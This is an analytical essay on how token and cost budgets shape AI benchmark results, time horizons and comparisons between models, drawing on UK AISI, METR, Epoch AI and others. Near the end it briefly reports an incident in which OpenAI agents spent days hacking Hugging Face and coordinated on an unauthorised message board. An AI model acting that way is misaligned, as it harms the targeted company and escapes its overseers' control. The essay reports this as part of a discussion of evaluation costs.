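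In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each submission, the scaffold prompted it to refine its answer or try something different. To stop pointless loops, the researchers ended a run when a second model classified at least three consecutive submissions as equivalent.

The researchers also varied the feedback on each answer. In half of the runs, they told the model only that its answer had been saved. In the other half, they told it whether the answer was correct, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench, and the run ended with the first fully correct answer. Each model attempted each task five times under both conditions, for a total of almost 24,000 runs. In the security tests, the models always got feedback on whether they had succeeded.

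### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their cap with the score at the budget typical of published tests. Where published budgets varied, they used the highest. The table shows the average gain for the six models. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the caps exceed the usual budgets by very different factors.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
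|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam vary so much between models that the reported spread is almost as large as the average gain. The 12 FrontierMath problems are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them.

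McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks have little room to rise beyond the usual budgets. This seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, at least up to 30 million tokens. On TerminalBench, the gain is small mainly because the cap is only 37 percent above the starting point. Over that range, the score rose almost as steeply as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap.

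The starting point of 7.3 million tokens is also unusually high for TerminalBench. The benchmark limits time rather than tokens, from 10 minutes for some tasks to 3.3 hours for others, with a median of 15 minutes. The researchers found that their own agents used 0.9 million tokens within the shortest limit and 7.3 million within the longest. Most tasks have limits much closer to the shortest.

This explains why UK AISI could report a much larger gain in July, about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks. It compared 10 million tokens with one million, which is near the bottom of the usual range for both. The 25 percent is probably a relative increase, because the same post gives about 22 percent for mathematics and academic questions, and neither FrontierMath nor Humanity's Last Exam gained close to 22 points. The six models ended at about 66 percent on the software benchmarks, so they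 would have scored about 53 percent at one million tokens and gained perhaps 13 points by ten million. On SWE-Bench Pro they gained almost nothing after 16 million. An evaluator who stops SWE-Bench Pro after 50 turns, or roughly half a million tokens, misses most of the gain, but 250 turns are enough to get nearly all of it.

The security tests showed the most room for improvement. On the self-contained exercises, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models' scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, while the oldest model had levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

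HealthBench is the exception, since all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code, and that it cannot check a medical answer this way. But the models hardly used the extra budget. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and none reached 10 million tokens. Repetition also ended 98 percent of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and 94 percent on FrontierMath. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback exhausted their budget. A flat curve may mean only that the model began repeating itself under this scaffold, and a scaffold that made it search longer or check its facts might still raise the score.

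Readers of published scores often cannot tell how close a test came to a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, and 69 percent of them gave no token budget.

### Correct answers among many guesses

This study counts a run as solved if any of its submissions is correct, which rewards guessing. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model could have tried every option. Even so, the best result on that benchmark was 25 points higher than the first submission when the model learned which answers were wrong, and 9 points higher when it did not.

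In ordinary use, someone who asks a model an expert question usually can't tell it which of its answers are wrong. McFadyen and colleagues accept this and consider such feedback realistic mainly where an outside check exists, as with running code or formal proofs. However, models that received feedback on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench were not significantly more likely to solve a task eventually. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget still raised scores by 8.3 points without feedback, compared with 15.5 points with it.

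Even without feedback, though, the scoring gives a model credit for a correct answer that it later abandoned, while a user would normally receive only the last answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models abandoned good answers, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct solutions. In a small pilot, having a model pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

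This also limits UK AISI's claim that a low-budget score is a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which longer reasoning or longer conversations made models less accurate. Their own curves never fall, so they cannot show such harm. If only the last answer counts, a model can score lower with a larger budget, and in that case its low-budget score is not a lower bound. The claim holds for the best answer a model produces along the way, which is the relevant one if someone can check the answers.

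### What newer models do with a large budget

A newer model can beat an older one by solving tasks the older one never solves, by solving the same tasks more often, or by using fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separate these effects into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs. For tasks within reach, reliability is the share of runs that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs for a solution.

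They estimate how each changes with a model's release date, for a task of average difficulty. Their estimates are below, converted into the difference between the oldest and the newest model on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Cyber CTFs | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
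| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

Reach improved on every benchmark. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the security exercises, it improved most on the harder tasks. A low token cap hides progress when the newly solved tasks take many tokens. It would still show progress if newer models only did the same work with fewer tokens.

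The token savings need careful interpretation because newer models solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens. When the researchers looked only at tasks that every model could solve, the saving on the security exercises fell from 75 to 60 percent. UK AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

UK AISI also claims that newer models gain more from each increase in the budget, so fixed-budget tests fall further behind with every generation. However, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, found no consistent trend in the gain per token in its August 2026 paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Scores eventually levelled off for models from every release period, though the largest useful budget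 grew over time.

McFadyen and colleagues' data fit UK AISI's claim on only some benchmarks. Newer models improved clearly faster with additional tokens than older ones on the security exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but the other three benchmarks showed little or no such trend. In both accounts, the useful budget has grown, so a cap high enough for last year's models may be too low for this year's.

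### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can also split a large budget across several independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that uses the whole budget with ten runs that each use a tenth of it. On TerminalBench, for example, they compared one run of 10 million tokens with ten of one million. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget from which ten runs do better |
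|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

At the full cap, ten short runs did better on average on every benchmark. For HealthBench, which awards partial credit, the researchers counted a score above the median as a success. The ten runs did better there even though a larger budget for a single run had made almost no difference. A model that settles on a poor answer tends to repeat it, whereas a fresh run may start differently. To benefit, a user has to recognise the good answer among the ten, which is hard in medicine.

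On the other three benchmarks, each run needs a large budget before splitting the budget across several runs helps. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain this task by task in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. For any given task, the number of tokens a successful run takes varies little on a logarithmic scale. If a task takes about five million tokens, ten runs of one million will almost always fail, but a single run of ten million has a fair chance of succeeding. The smooth curve for a whole benchmark comes from adding up many tasks, each with its own narrow range. New models also solve new tasks that are hard to predict from older results, so Jorgensen and colleagues expect evaluators will have to keep lengthening their runs.

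McFadyen and colleagues found that the advantage of splitting shrank with newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored lower with ten short runs than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did so on TerminalBench.

The best way to divide a token budget may also lie between one long session and many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (September 2026) tested agents on a shape-packing puzzle with 100 million tokens in total. Three sessions earned an Elo rating 264 points above one long session and 355 points above ten short ones. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 264 points means winning about 82 percent of comparisons. After the first few context compactions, the agents improved no faster than they would have by starting over. A single long run can therefore level off even when using the same tokens for a second or third attempt would still raise the score.

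### Longer tasks need more tokens

In July, UK AISI also compared the tokens a task takes with the time a skilled person needs for it. It used 78 of its own security tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own. For each task, it counted the tokens in the successful run that used the fewest, across all models, so that wasteful agents would not inflate the figures. Tasks that take people longer tended to take more tokens, with considerable variation.

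A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, while the model can still finish the short ones. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model, even the most capable, would have failed a test capped at 10 million.

It is less clear how fast the need for tokens grows as tasks get longer. UK AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It also says that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. These figures are inconsistent if the exponent describes how tokens grow with human time, which is how the post's chart presents the data. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so the hour-long task would need about 18 (60^0.7) to 60 times as many tokens. Going from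 thousands to millions is an increase of about 1,000 times, which would require an exponent of about 1.7.

The fit may instead predict human time from tokens, with human time growing as tokens to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. Tokens would then grow as human time to the power of 1.0 to 1.4, and an hour-long task would need 60 to 350 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. At the upper end, if a one-minute task needs 5,000 tokens, an hour-long task needs 1.7 million, in line with the first two round figures. A 40-hour working week would need about 340 million, still short of billions. UK AISI does not state which variable the fit predicts, and elsewhere in the post it calls the relationship proportional, which would mean an exponent of 1.

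The choice between these readings affects how high a cap should be. If one-hour tasks need two million tokens, ten-hour tasks need 10 to 20 million on the first reading and 20 to 54 million on the second. Both estimates could be too low, because the data include only tasks that some agent solved within its budget, and so leave out long tasks that would have taken more tokens than the cap.

In February 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that two kinds of spending should be kept separate. In the first, an evaluator keeps spending more to improve the result on one task, with diminishing returns. In the second, the spending rises because the task is bigger and takes more work. If a job takes a person ten times as long and an agent ten times as many tokens, the agent still costs the same fraction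 of the person's pay. Using the same token cap for every task therefore allows a generous budget for a ten-minute task and a tiny one for a week's work.

### How the budget changes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. UK AISI uses 80 percent for its security tasks. It estimated the horizon at several budgets from the same runs. For each budget, it counted a run as a failure if the model succeeded only after exceeding that budget.

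For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours at 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Either budget can be legitimate, depending on what the test is for. The 2-hour figure applies to someone who will use 2.5 million tokens on a task, but it would mislead a government that wants to know what a well-funded group could do.

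These figures weakly suggest that human time grows as tokens to the power of 0.7, rather than the reverse. A budget 20 times as large lengthened the horizon sevenfold, close to the predicted 20^0.7 ≈ 8. If tokens instead grew as human time to the power of 0.7, the same increase could have lengthened the horizon up to 72-fold. The evidence is weak because models also fail for reasons that more tokens do not fix, and those failures shorten the horizon whichever relation holds.

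The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, the trend in the horizon is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every four months at the lower budget, it would double every two and a half months at the higher one. New data have changed the trend by a similar amount. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. A forecast based on such a trend therefore has to include the budget, or readers may mistake the effect of a different budget for a change in the models.

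### Tests where a larger budget changed little

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, reports that all the models it examined did better with larger budgets, but most levelled off far below the limit. METR considered its limits high enough for scores to plateau.

In February 2026, METR repeated the check with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). The success curve had not clearly flattened at the original budget of 8 million tokens, so METR reran the whole test with 32 million. The preliminary estimate of the time horizon barely changed. This is better evidence than a simulated cap, because the agent actually had the larger budget and received messages about how much was left.

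The two institutes' results are partly compatible. METR raised its budget fourfold, from 8 million tokens to 32 million, while UK AISI compared budgets across a 20-fold range starting at 2.5 million. Opus 4.5 is also older than the models that gained most in UK AISI's tests. A larger budget can raise the score only if the test contains tasks that need it, so a plateau may reflect a shortage of very long tasks. In March, UK AISI cited METR's findings as a reason to doubt that the security results would apply to all software tasks.

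A larger budget does not always raise scores on security tests either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (January 2026) includes runs on Cybench, a public security benchmark, with limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens. One model, identified only as Model E, often reached its limit but gained almost nothing from the larger budget. A single doubling adds little even when scores rise steadily with budget, so this result does not rule out gains at 50 million tokens.

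A higher cap also lets failing runs continue longer, which adds to the cost. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a comparison of 27 models on 191 tasks that require tools, failed runs typically took about twice as many rounds as successful ones. UK AISI and Irregular suggest tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. It is high at very small budgets because hardly any runs succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mainly prolong runs that have little chance of succeeding. They recommend the budget at which the cost per success is lowest, to measure capability without overspending.

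However, the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success can be well below the plateau. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, each success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the lower limit and 167 million at the higher one. But a test that stopped at the lower limit would find only a sixth of the successes. Cost per success is useful for judging whether a model is economical to use, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can do the task at all needs a larger budget.

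### Runs of up to a billion tokens

The largest budgets so far come from a benchmark of whole software projects that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR and describes in *MirrorCode*. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original, read the documentation and see some of the tests. The 25 programs range from small utilities to interpreters for programming languages, and most have a budget of one billion tokens per run.

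The agent works with context compaction and can test its code any number of times during a run. This feedback is realistic, because a programmer copying an existing program could also compare the outputs. Epoch AI explains that the agent never sees about a third of the tests and that the new program has to pass all of them, so guessing does not help much.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so they do not strictly count as solutions, but Epoch AI considers them nearly perfect. Many software benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per task. A $10 limit would have stopped this run at 4 percent of its eventual cost.

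Some runs did not reach a plateau even with these budgets. In Epoch AI's first results, agents were still making progress on harder programs when they hit their token limits (summary reproduced in the newsletter Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12*, 2026). Epoch AI thought Opus 4.6 would plausibly finish the hardest, the programming language Pkl, with a larger budget. The models may have seen the original source code in training, since most of the programs are public. They succeeded on some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did, but Epoch AI cannot rule out that memory helped.

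Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens per run on its public leaderboard but also sets a time limit of seven days. One earlier run on a large program took 19 days and cost $2,600, so the new limit would have cut it short. An agent with an average transcript of 300,000 tokens would have to complete about 33,000 turns in a week, or one every 18 seconds, to use all 10 billion tokens. An agent that compiles and tests a large program will often be slower than that and reach the time limit before it uses all its tokens.

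## The case for comparing models at a stated cost

A $2,600 run can show that a model can rebuild a large program. A customer choosing between two models also needs to know how much each would cost for the same work, and a score measured at the point where more spending no longer improves it doesn't include that information. Some researchers therefore treat spending as part of what a test measures and think a score means little without its cost.

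The main argument for comparing models at a stated cost is that spending more money can raise accuracy without any improvement in the model. A July 2026 note on capability metrics from METR quotes an example from *AI Agents That Matter*, a 2025 paper. AlphaCode, a system for programming problems, solved almost none of them on the first try, more than 15 percent with 1,000 retries and more than 30 percent with a million. On a leaderboard that lists only accuracy, the version with a million retries looks twice as good as the version with 1,000, and readers can't see that it made a thousand times as many attempts.

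### Accuracy and cost on nine benchmarks

The same researchers later built a leaderboard that also shows cost, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). They tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. The researchers spread the runs over hundreds of virtual machines and finished in hours instead of the weeks it would have taken to do them one at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75.

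For each benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues draw a frontier showing the best accuracy available at each level of spending, including what can be achieved by splitting tasks between agents. Suppose one agent scores 40 percent for $10 and another scores 60 percent for $100. Sending half of the tasks to each gives about 50 percent for $55. A third agent that scores 48 percent for $60 is therefore off the frontier, even though it is more accurate than the first and cheaper than the second.

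The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. In the other eight, a cheaper agent did at least as well. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, GPT-5 and o4-mini both scored 30 percent, but GPT-5 cost about five times as much. Opus 4.1 reached the frontier on one of the eight benchmarks it attempted, and DeepSeek-R1 on none. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached it most often, on seven of nine. But an agent can be on the frontier because it is very cheap, even if it is only moderately accurate, so this doesn't make Gemini 2.0 Flash the best choice for most work.

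The scaffold also affects the cost. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Kapoor and colleagues report that GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with one called Browser-Use cost $1,577. Their accuracy differed by two percentage points. The two agents use different models with different prices, so we can't tell from this example how much of the ninefold gap is due to the scaffold, although Kapoor and colleagues attribute the gap to it. In comparisons from the same study that hold the model fixed, a general-purpose scaffold was cheaper than a specialised one in 20 of 24 cases, but the specialised one was usually more accurate. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a short version of the bug-fixing benchmark, the specialised scaffold was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

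In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. The high setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so this result does little to contradict the gains that UK AISI found at millions of tokens.

### Two models whose curves cross

How an evaluator compares two models matters mainly when each scores higher than the other at some levels of spending. METR lists about ten possible measures, all based on how the agent's score and a skilled person's score change with spending.

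Two hypothetical models work on a task scored from 0 to 100. Model A is cheap to run, but its score soon stops rising. Model B requires more spending before it makes progress, but it reaches a higher score. A person doing the same task gains one point for every $10 of pay.

| Spending | Model A | Model B | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $10 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| $30 | 45 | 40 | 3 |
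| $100 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| $300 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| $1,000 | 50 | 70 | 100 |

From these curves, an evaluator can make either model the winner.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $10 | 40 | 20 | A |
| Score at $100 | 50 | 60 | B |
| Spending needed for 40 points | $10 | $30 | A |
| Spending needed for 60 points | never gets there | $100 | B |
| Score at the plateau | 50 | 70 | B |
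| Person's cost divided by model's cost, at 40 points | 40 | 13 | A |
| Largest saving compared with a person | $420 | $500 | B |
| Expenditure horizon | $500 | $700 | B |

The last three rows compare each model with a person. A person would need $400 to reach 40 points, which is 40 times what Model A needs and about 13 times what Model B needs. The largest saving is the biggest gap between what a person would charge for a result and the cost of getting it from the model. Model A does $450 worth of work for $30, a saving of $420, and Model B does $600 worth for $100, a saving of $500. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the model still does at least as well as a person paid the same amount. It is $500 for Model A, the budget at which a person matches its score of 50 points, and $700 for Model B.

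METR's time horizon, measured at a fixed budget, is a similar measure. With a budget of $10, Model A does the equivalent of $400 of human work and Model B does $200. With $100, Model A does $500 and Model B does $600, so which model ranks higher again depends on the budget.

Each of these measures is suited to a different question, so none is wrong. If we know what a point is worth to the user, we can choose between the models by subtracting each one's cost from the value of its points. At $1 a point, Model A is worth at most $30 after costs (40 points for $10) and Model B at most $10. At $10 a point, Model B is ahead, $500 to $420, as in the comparison with a person. With the spending levels in the table, the order changes at about $4.67 a point. A public leaderboard cannot make this calculation for its many readers because they value the results differently.

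Each measure also fails under different conditions. A score at fixed spending is enough if the curves flatten early, but misleading if they are still rising at the chosen budget. The score at the plateau does not exist if the curve never flattens, and the spending needed for a fixed score is infinite for a model that never reaches it. If a model beats people at every budget, its expenditure horizon has no finite value, although the ratio of costs remains useful, as METR notes. That case is becoming more common as models improve.

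METR tested the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models started from a record set in March 2026 and worked independently, each with up to $10,000 per run. METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to speed up the training by another one percent, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The models' horizons ranged from $0, where a person is the better investment at any budget, to $3,300, where the model and a person would each achieve a speedup of about 1.3 percent for that amount. METR stresses that the human figure, which affects every horizon, is very uncertain. People spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, so the cost of a one percent speedup depends heavily on luck.

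### Publishing the whole curve

A reader who has the full curve can choose a measure that suits their purpose. At the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued for reporting the full curve. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he says that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety, and proposes evaluating models by curves of performance against computation. In a June 2026 post, he also suggested the alternative of telling the model its budget.

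When a curve is drawn from a single long run, the smaller budgets are only simulated. Evaluators can fix this weakness by telling the model its budget. METR notes that people also plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and advises evaluators to tell both agents and people their budget and how they will be scored. It adds that nobody knows how much difference this makes in practice.

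Running a model separately at each budget adds little to the total cost, because the largest budget accounts for most of it. Runs at $1, $10 and $100 cost at most $111, compared with $100 for one long run that simulates the smaller budgets. An evaluator who can afford the largest run can therefore nearly always afford the smaller ones too.

### Tokens, dollars or hours

An evaluator has to choose a unit for stating cost, and the choice can change the ranking. Kapoor and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.1 on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks when they measured cost in dollars, but in three when they measured it in tokens. The model used relatively few tokens, but each was expensive.

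Token counts do not change when a provider changes its prices, so they are suitable for comparing the same model over time or under different scaffolds. They are a poor guide to cost across models because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and developers divide text into tokens in different ways. Evaluators also disagree about whether to count text that the model rereads.

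Dollars measure what a customer pays, and are the only one of the three units that can also cover a person's wages, rented computers and the experiments an agent runs. METR recommends including all of these. But dollar figures go out of date. OpenAI's o3 became 80 percent cheaper after its release, so a run that cost $10 at launch later cost $2 for the same tokens. If a rival's run cost $5 throughout, o3 went from twice the price to less than half without any change in either model. Kapoor and colleagues used the prices of 24 September 2025 and made them easy to update. Other evaluators can make their costs easy to update by publishing input, cached and output token counts along with the dollar total.

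Elapsed time matters to someone waiting for a result, but it is the hardest of the three to measure fairly. Kapoor and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they ran so many tasks in parallel that providers' rate limits sometimes slowed the agents. A customer running one task would not have had that delay.

Hours are also a misleading basis for comparing agents with people. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives the example of OpenAI's PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers. The best attempts by people with doctorates in the field scored about twice as high as the best agent, but the people had four times as long. Giving them more time may have been reasonable in April 2025, when models' results stopped improving after a few hours of work. Even with equal hours, the two sides could spend very different amounts of money,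 since an hour of an agent's work can cost much less than an hour of an expert's.

### What an hour of human work costs from an agent

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether agents were getting cheaper or more expensive relative to the people they might replace. Time horizons had grown exponentially for years, but models had also become larger and used more tokens per task. If spending grew faster than the horizon, the record-setting agents would be less and less competitive with people on cost, even as they took on longer tasks.

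Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of having it do a task at its 50 percent time horizon, divided by the time a person needs for that task. An agent that spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $10 an hour, however quickly it works. METR had published a chart of time horizon against spending for several models, and Ord read two points off each curve. One is the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest. The other is the start of the plateau, which he defined as the point where spending 10 percent more lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent.

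At their sweet spots, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Closer to the plateau, this cost advantage shrank or disappeared. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour, and o3's reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. That is about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, so a task 2.7 times as long cost around 25 times as much.

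Attempts at these prices also succeed only half the time, so each success costs twice as much. GPT-5's $120 an hour becomes $240 per hour of successful work, double the engineer's rate. Even this figure assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and that the user can recognise a failure without paying someone to check.

Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that part of the growth in time horizons came from unsustainable spending, and that practical use would increasingly lag behind the headline trend. For test designers, this would mean that a model is the worst value on the longest tasks it can do.

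Ord called this moderate evidence, and it has several weaknesses. The chart covered only a few models, the correlation was weak, and METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of an older one. He also did not plot hourly cost against release date, which would have tested the claim about growth directly.

Later results do not fit a simple extrapolation. In Epoch AI's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the gotree toolkit for $251, a job that Epoch AI estimated would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is $0.37 to $3.14 per hour of human work, for a task at least 40 times as long as the longest in Ord's analysis. This was one nearly perfect result on a task where the agent could check its output against the original program, so it does not give a typical price. But it shows that long tasks are not always expensive by the hour. The cost also depends on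 whether the agent can tell that it is making progress.

Ord's concern is compatible with the falling price of AI. METR quotes Gundlach and colleagues, who found in 2026 that any fixed level of capability quickly becomes much cheaper, while the best performance available keeps getting more expensive. A task may be uneconomical when a model can first do it and cheap a year or two later.

### Why a modest cap does not suit tests for danger

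People who test models for dangerous abilities object that a typical customer's budget is the wrong limit for their tests. A company would not pay $10,000 for an agent to do $2,000 worth of work, but a criminal group might pay that much for a break-in that brings in $1 million, and a government might not care about the return. UK AISI therefore warns that tests with modest limits can miss substantial capabilities.

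Falling prices strengthen the objection. After a price cut as large as o3's, an attack that used $10,000 worth of tokens costs $2,000. If an evaluator had capped the original test at $2,000 because few attackers would spend more, the test would have missed an attack that the same model could soon carry out within the cap. A developer that keeps a model on sale for a year has to consider what users will be able to afford by the end of that year.

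This is a good argument against low caps, but not against stating the cost. A government that learns a model can break into a company network will want to know whether the attack costs $60 or $600,000, because the cost determines how many people could afford it. UK AISI itself describes capability as a curve rather than a single score.

Low token caps are also useful in tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's note quotes UK AISI's explanation that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates on its security tasks would be too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap keeps the tasks hard enough to distinguish between models.

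### Who can pay for such tests

Kapoor and colleagues spent $40,000 on their tests but left out Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000 more. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 instead. The average cost of running a model through one of their benchmarks ranged from $13 to more than $450. OpenAI gave them free credits to test its models. Such credits make independent testing possible, but they leave outside testers partly dependent on the company they are assessing.

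Testing costs much more if the aim is to measure what a model can do for a very wealthy user. The newsletter Signal to Noise quotes Brown's estimate that testing a model with $1 million of computation per attempt might cost billions of dollars for each release, because an accurate benchmark can need dozens of attempts on each of hundreds of problems. Making 24 attempts on each of 200 problems, for example, would cost $4.8 billion. An evaluator could save most of that by making only a few attempts at the highest budget, but the estimate of how often the model succeeds would be much less precise.

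Investigating what agents have already done can also be expensive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and coordinated on a message board that nobody had authorised. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research did the work. In October 2026, METR put the cost at about $400,000 in AI model credits over six days, and estimated that a two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million. Two months at the same daily rate would cost about $4 million, so METR must have assumed heavier use of the models or included other expenses.

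These figures are for an investigation rather than a benchmark, but they give an idea of what it costs outsiders to scrutinize large groups of agents. The estimate for two months is at least 250 times what Kapoor and colleagues spent on all their runs. A university group with $40,000 could pay for 0.6 days at the rate of the original investigation. Developers can run their own models without paying the retail price, so they may be the only ones who know the shape of the curve at the largest budgets.

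## Why models stop or go wrong on long instances

A larger token budget raises a score only if too few tokens caused the failures. A model can also fail on a long task because it stops early, makes a mistake partway through or lacks a method for solving it. Each of these failures scores zero, so an evaluator needs other evidence to tell the causes apart.

| Cause | What would identify it | What should help |
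|---|---|---|
| No room left | The run ends at a limit, or the shortest complete answer is longer than the limit | A higher limit or a more compact answer |
| Mistaken belief that there is no room | The model says the answer is too long and stops, although the answer would fit | Different training, or smaller requests |
| Accumulated slips | The model gets single steps right and starts well, but flawless runs become rarer as the task gets longer | Fewer errors per step, or checks that catch them |
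| Not knowing the method | The model fails on short instances too, or makes legal moves that lead nowhere | Supplying the method |

Several of these problems can occur in one run. For example, a model that has made a few mistakes may reach the token limit while trying to fix them.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the result. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and t steps with probability p^t. The horizon length is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen success rate s. Setting p^t = s and taking logarithms gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so

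t = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of one half, the horizon is 69 steps (−0.6931 / −0.01005) at a step accuracy of 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999. The table also gives the chance of a flawless solution to the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks (255 moves) and ten disks (1,023 moves).

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Eight disks | Ten disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 7.7% | 0.003% |
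| 0.999 | 693 steps | 77% | 36% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 97% | 90% |

When p is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. A model whose accuracy per step improves from 99 to 99.9 percent gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps but can complete tasks ten times as long.

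The rule also shows that accuracy can drop suddenly even when nothing in the model has broken down. In the Apple study by Shojaee and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.3 percent. At the same step accuracy, it would solve only 3.3 percent of nine-disk puzzles, because they take twice as many moves. It would then have a 43 percent chance of failing all 25 attempts, as it did in the study.

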